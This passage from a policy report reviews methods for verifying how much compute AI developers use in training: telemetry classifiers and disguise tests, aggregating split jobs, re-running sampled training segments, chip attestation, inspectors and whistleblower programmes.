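The researchers also played both sides of a contest over five rounds. In each round they invented new disguises, tested the existing classifier on them and then retrained it. They ended up with 20 families of disguise. To test the retrained classifier, they left one family out of its training data at a time and measured how often it detected that family:

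| Round | Detection by the previous classifier | Detection after retraining, with the tested disguise left out |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6–96% | 59–100% |
| 2 | 20–95% | 80–100% |
| 3 | 48–57% | 87–100% |
| 4, one chip | 83–100% | 98–100% |
| 4, several chips | 71–100% | 99.6–100% |
| 5, designed with knowledge of the classifier's workings | 6–100% | 43–87% |

The last column may overstate how well a retrained classifier would handle a completely new kind of disguise, because this one had already been trained on other disguises from the same round. A regulator facing a new kind might at first do no better than the middle column. The fifth round also suggests that a regulator should keep the details of its classifier secret.

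The tests were small compared with the training that governments want to regulate. None used more than eight chips or one machine, and the largest model trained had 70 billion parameters. Rahman and Tajdari expect larger runs to remain recognisable because the chips have to exchange so much data, but they haven't tested this. They tested only Nvidia chips, and their list of training runs has no category for reinforcement learning.

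Most importantly, they assume that nobody has tampered with the readings. This is reasonable when a cloud provider monitors a customer, who doesn't control the underlying system. A developer with its own data centre does control it, so a regulator would need hardware that protects the readings. Separate meters would also help. In 49 tests on a desktop computer, the researchers also measured power at the wall socket. Some disguises that affected the chip's readings also raised the rest of the machine's power use noticeably.

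Telemetry of this kind can show that a chip is training something, but not how many operations were used to train a particular model. Baker and colleagues consider such classification too coarse to verify compliance on its own.

### Finding training that has been split up

*Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) proposes a way to add up the parts of training that a developer has divided among several jobs or providers.

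First, each provider compares a job with limits on its total operations, its operations per second and the speed of the network between its machines. A job over all three limits counts as training, and a job over one or two counts as possible training. For a legal threshold of 10²⁶ operations, Seferis and Fist suggest setting the limit on total operations at 10²⁴, because a small job may be part of a larger one.

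The method then adds up each customer's training and possible training. It counts jobs together if they ran one after another, or if they ran at the same time and exchanged more than a set amount of data. For example, a customer might run 12 jobs of 9 × 10²⁴ operations each, one after another, at three providers. Each job is well below 10²⁶ operations, but the total is 1.08 × 10²⁶, so a regulator would inspect the customer.

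Seferis and Fist argue that disguising a job doesn't help, because a disguise can add activity but can't reduce the computation training needs. That holds for an additive meter, but a share-based meter could give a lower reading when a disguise adds activity.

The method rests on argument rather than experiments, and it needs several conditions to hold:

- Fewer than ten providers can host training on this scale.
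- They record the necessary measurements and know who their customers are.
- They report large jobs to each other or to a regulator, which so far happens only in part.
- Developers want to finish training within about 18 months.

It would also produce many false alarms. Seferis and Fist would set the limit on operations per second so low that training a leading model below it would take at least three years. For a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train, the limit would equal the output of about 2,700 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. Any customer that exceeded it would face an inspection, even if it only ran finished models for the public. The method therefore gives a regulator a list of customers to examine, but not a compute total for each model.

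The main weakness of checking compute through network traffic is that it could miss training that needs almost no communication between sites. Seferis and Fist cite experiments that cut communication 500-fold, but only for models with up to a billion parameters. They argue that even a thousandfold cut would leave noticeable traffic when training a leading model.

*De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* (Sarbakysh and Moskvin, 2026) provides some experimental evidence, though from only four chips in two machines. Ordinary training sent 2 to 3 gigabytes per second between the machines, while text inference averaged about 10 kilobytes per second. A low-communication training method cut total traffic from over 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes, but it still produced regular bursts of at least 150 megabytes per second, which an alarm set at 1 megabyte per second would easily catch.

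Image generation came closer to the alarm level, at up to 700 kilobytes per second, and loading a model onto the machines briefly exceeded it. The operator controlled the software that produced the traffic figures, so a regulator could not rely on them without further protection. A regulator also can't use them to distinguish inference on one model from inference on another.

### Re-running a sample

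Repeating a small part of a training run takes much less compute than repeating all of it. In Nguyen and colleagues' system, the developer regularly saves the model's state during training and publishes a digital fingerprint of these records, so any later change would show. A checker picks short segments at random, repeats the steps from the saved state and compares the results. If the developer kept honest records, the results match almost exactly over such short segments.

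If the developer fabricated a share *s* of the segments and the checker repeats *k* of them, the chance of catching at least one fake is at least

1 − (1 − *s*)ᵏ.

If a tenth of the segments in a run are fake, a checker who repeats 44 segments chosen at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one fake. If only a hundredth are fake, the checker needs to repeat 459 for the same chance. These sample sizes don't depend on the length of the run, so the checker repeats a smaller fraction of a longer run.

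Nguyen and colleagues tested the system on three small neural networks, where it rejected at most 4.4% of honest runs. Checking the samples took less than 1.5 seconds per submission, but the whole procedure took 1.5 to 2.3 times as much work as training the network again, mainly because the checker also trained a comparison model. The sampling caught most of the cheating in these tests, so a version without the comparison model might work, but it would need another way to decide how large a mismatch to allow. The largest network tested had 500,000 parameters, and the larger Apertus model has 140,000 times as many.

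Other proposals also rely on re-running part of the computation. In *OVIG* (2026), a committee uses its own device to repeat the steps between saved states. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) argues that partial re-running could verify practically every property of a training run, including its data and the model's design. For this, the operator would have to give the complete record to a data centre that both sides trust.

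This would be strong evidence about the amount and type of the declared work, and it would expose a developer who claimed work that never happened, perhaps to collect a subsidy. It wouldn't reveal a second training run the developer had left out of the record, so Baker and colleagues combine re-running with power meters.

### Can the hardware vouch for the count?

In principle, a chip could count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key that its owner can't read. A regulator would then have to trust the chip instead of the company operating it.

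On Nvidia's Blackwell systems, attestation is currently a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, according to *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026). *EnclaveX* (2026) describes an equivalent check for Nvidia's older Hopper chips, which confirms that a chip is genuine, is running in its protected mode and has the expected driver and firmware. Neither description includes a count of operations, so a machine could presumably pass such a check and then train for a year or sit idle. A regulator would also need a metering program, and attestation could help confirm that the right one was running.

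Baker and colleagues describe a more ambitious system, in which a chip signs a certificate for each job, identifying the code and data used. A limited version already exists. The harder part is ensuring that the operator can't leave out any certificates.

The security record of such hardware is mixed. Baker and colleagues cite an Intel report of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of the technology. More seriously, Sakurai (2026), in *TEE Anchor*, describes practical attacks, disclosed in 2025, that someone with physical access to a server can carry out. Sakurai considers it unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for a robust hardware fix. The attacks target the server's main processor, not the AI chip, but a remote checker of the Blackwell systems relies on signed reports from both.

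Sakurai's remedy is a certificate that shows which organisation manages a machine, and checking it adds only about five milliseconds. This would reassure a customer who trusts a cloud company to guard its servers, but it would help a regulator less, because the organisation guarding the machine may have a reason to misreport. Sakurai doesn't try to protect against attackers who can reach the organisation's own machines. *PAL*M* (2026), a proposal for signed statements about large models, also assumes the chips are trustworthy and doesn't address physical attacks.

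Fixing a flaw in the hardware could mean replacing it. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. An alternative is to attach separate devices that both sides could inspect, such as power sensors or monitors on network cables. These would work with some existing chips, but they would provide only indirect evidence of what a chip was doing, so its utilisation would remain uncertain.

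### Inspectors and employees

Inspectors visiting a data centre can count chips, look for unreported machines and check whether anyone has tampered with a meter. These checks suit a limit on computing capacity, like the one in the US remote-access rule. They are much less useful for working out how many operations went into a model last year.

Employees may know that, and they may know what the work was for. For example, an engineer could notice that an "abandoned" experiment had become part of a finished model. Large projects have many potential witnesses. Baker and colleagues counted 287 listed contributors to OpenAI's GPT-4 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini.

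To protect whistleblowers, they suggest that officials regularly meet relevant employees in private, for the same amount of time each, so that an employer can't tell who reported something. Erben and colleagues point out that the EU's AI Act already applies existing whistleblower protections to reports of breaches.

Baker and colleagues think whistleblowing programmes could start with relatively little preparation, whereas it will probably be possible to evade the technical checks until research has advanced substantially. But they are unsure how well whistleblowing would work, because a company might involve only a few loyal people in a violation. They also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs, leaving fewer people who could report one.

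### When the count is right but the purpose is unknown

A regulator with a perfect count of every operation, each correctly labelled as training or inference, still wouldn't know whether the work was useful. Ethereum has the same limitation, since a pointless calculation uses as much gas as a useful one with the same steps. An additive gas fee doesn't require distinguishing the two, because both take up the same amount of block space. A flat charge per chip-hour wouldn't require it either.

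Anyone applying a rule that treats training and inference differently needs to know what the work was for. In the earlier EU example, a developer's total of 1.05 × 10²⁵ FLOP included 2 × 10²⁴ for synthetic data. Generating such data means running a finished model, so a perfect classifier would label that work as inference. Counting only the work labelled as training would give 8.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the EU threshold.

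Reinforcement learning causes a similar problem. Sarbakysh and Moskvin describe it as a large amount of inference combined with a small amount of conventional training. The inference helps improve the model, but on the chip it may look much like answering customers' questions.

Padding creates the opposite error. If a developer trained a model it had no use for, the chips would still draw power and perform training operations, and re-running a sample would confirm that the training took place. A regulator would need other evidence to exclude that work from the count.

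How a computation's results were used may be the best evidence of its purpose. Baker and colleagues suggest that developers could show where their training data came from, including the program that generated any synthetic data. A regulator could then connect that computation to the finished model. Proving that a computation contributed to no model is harder, because the regulator would have to know about every model the developer had trained.
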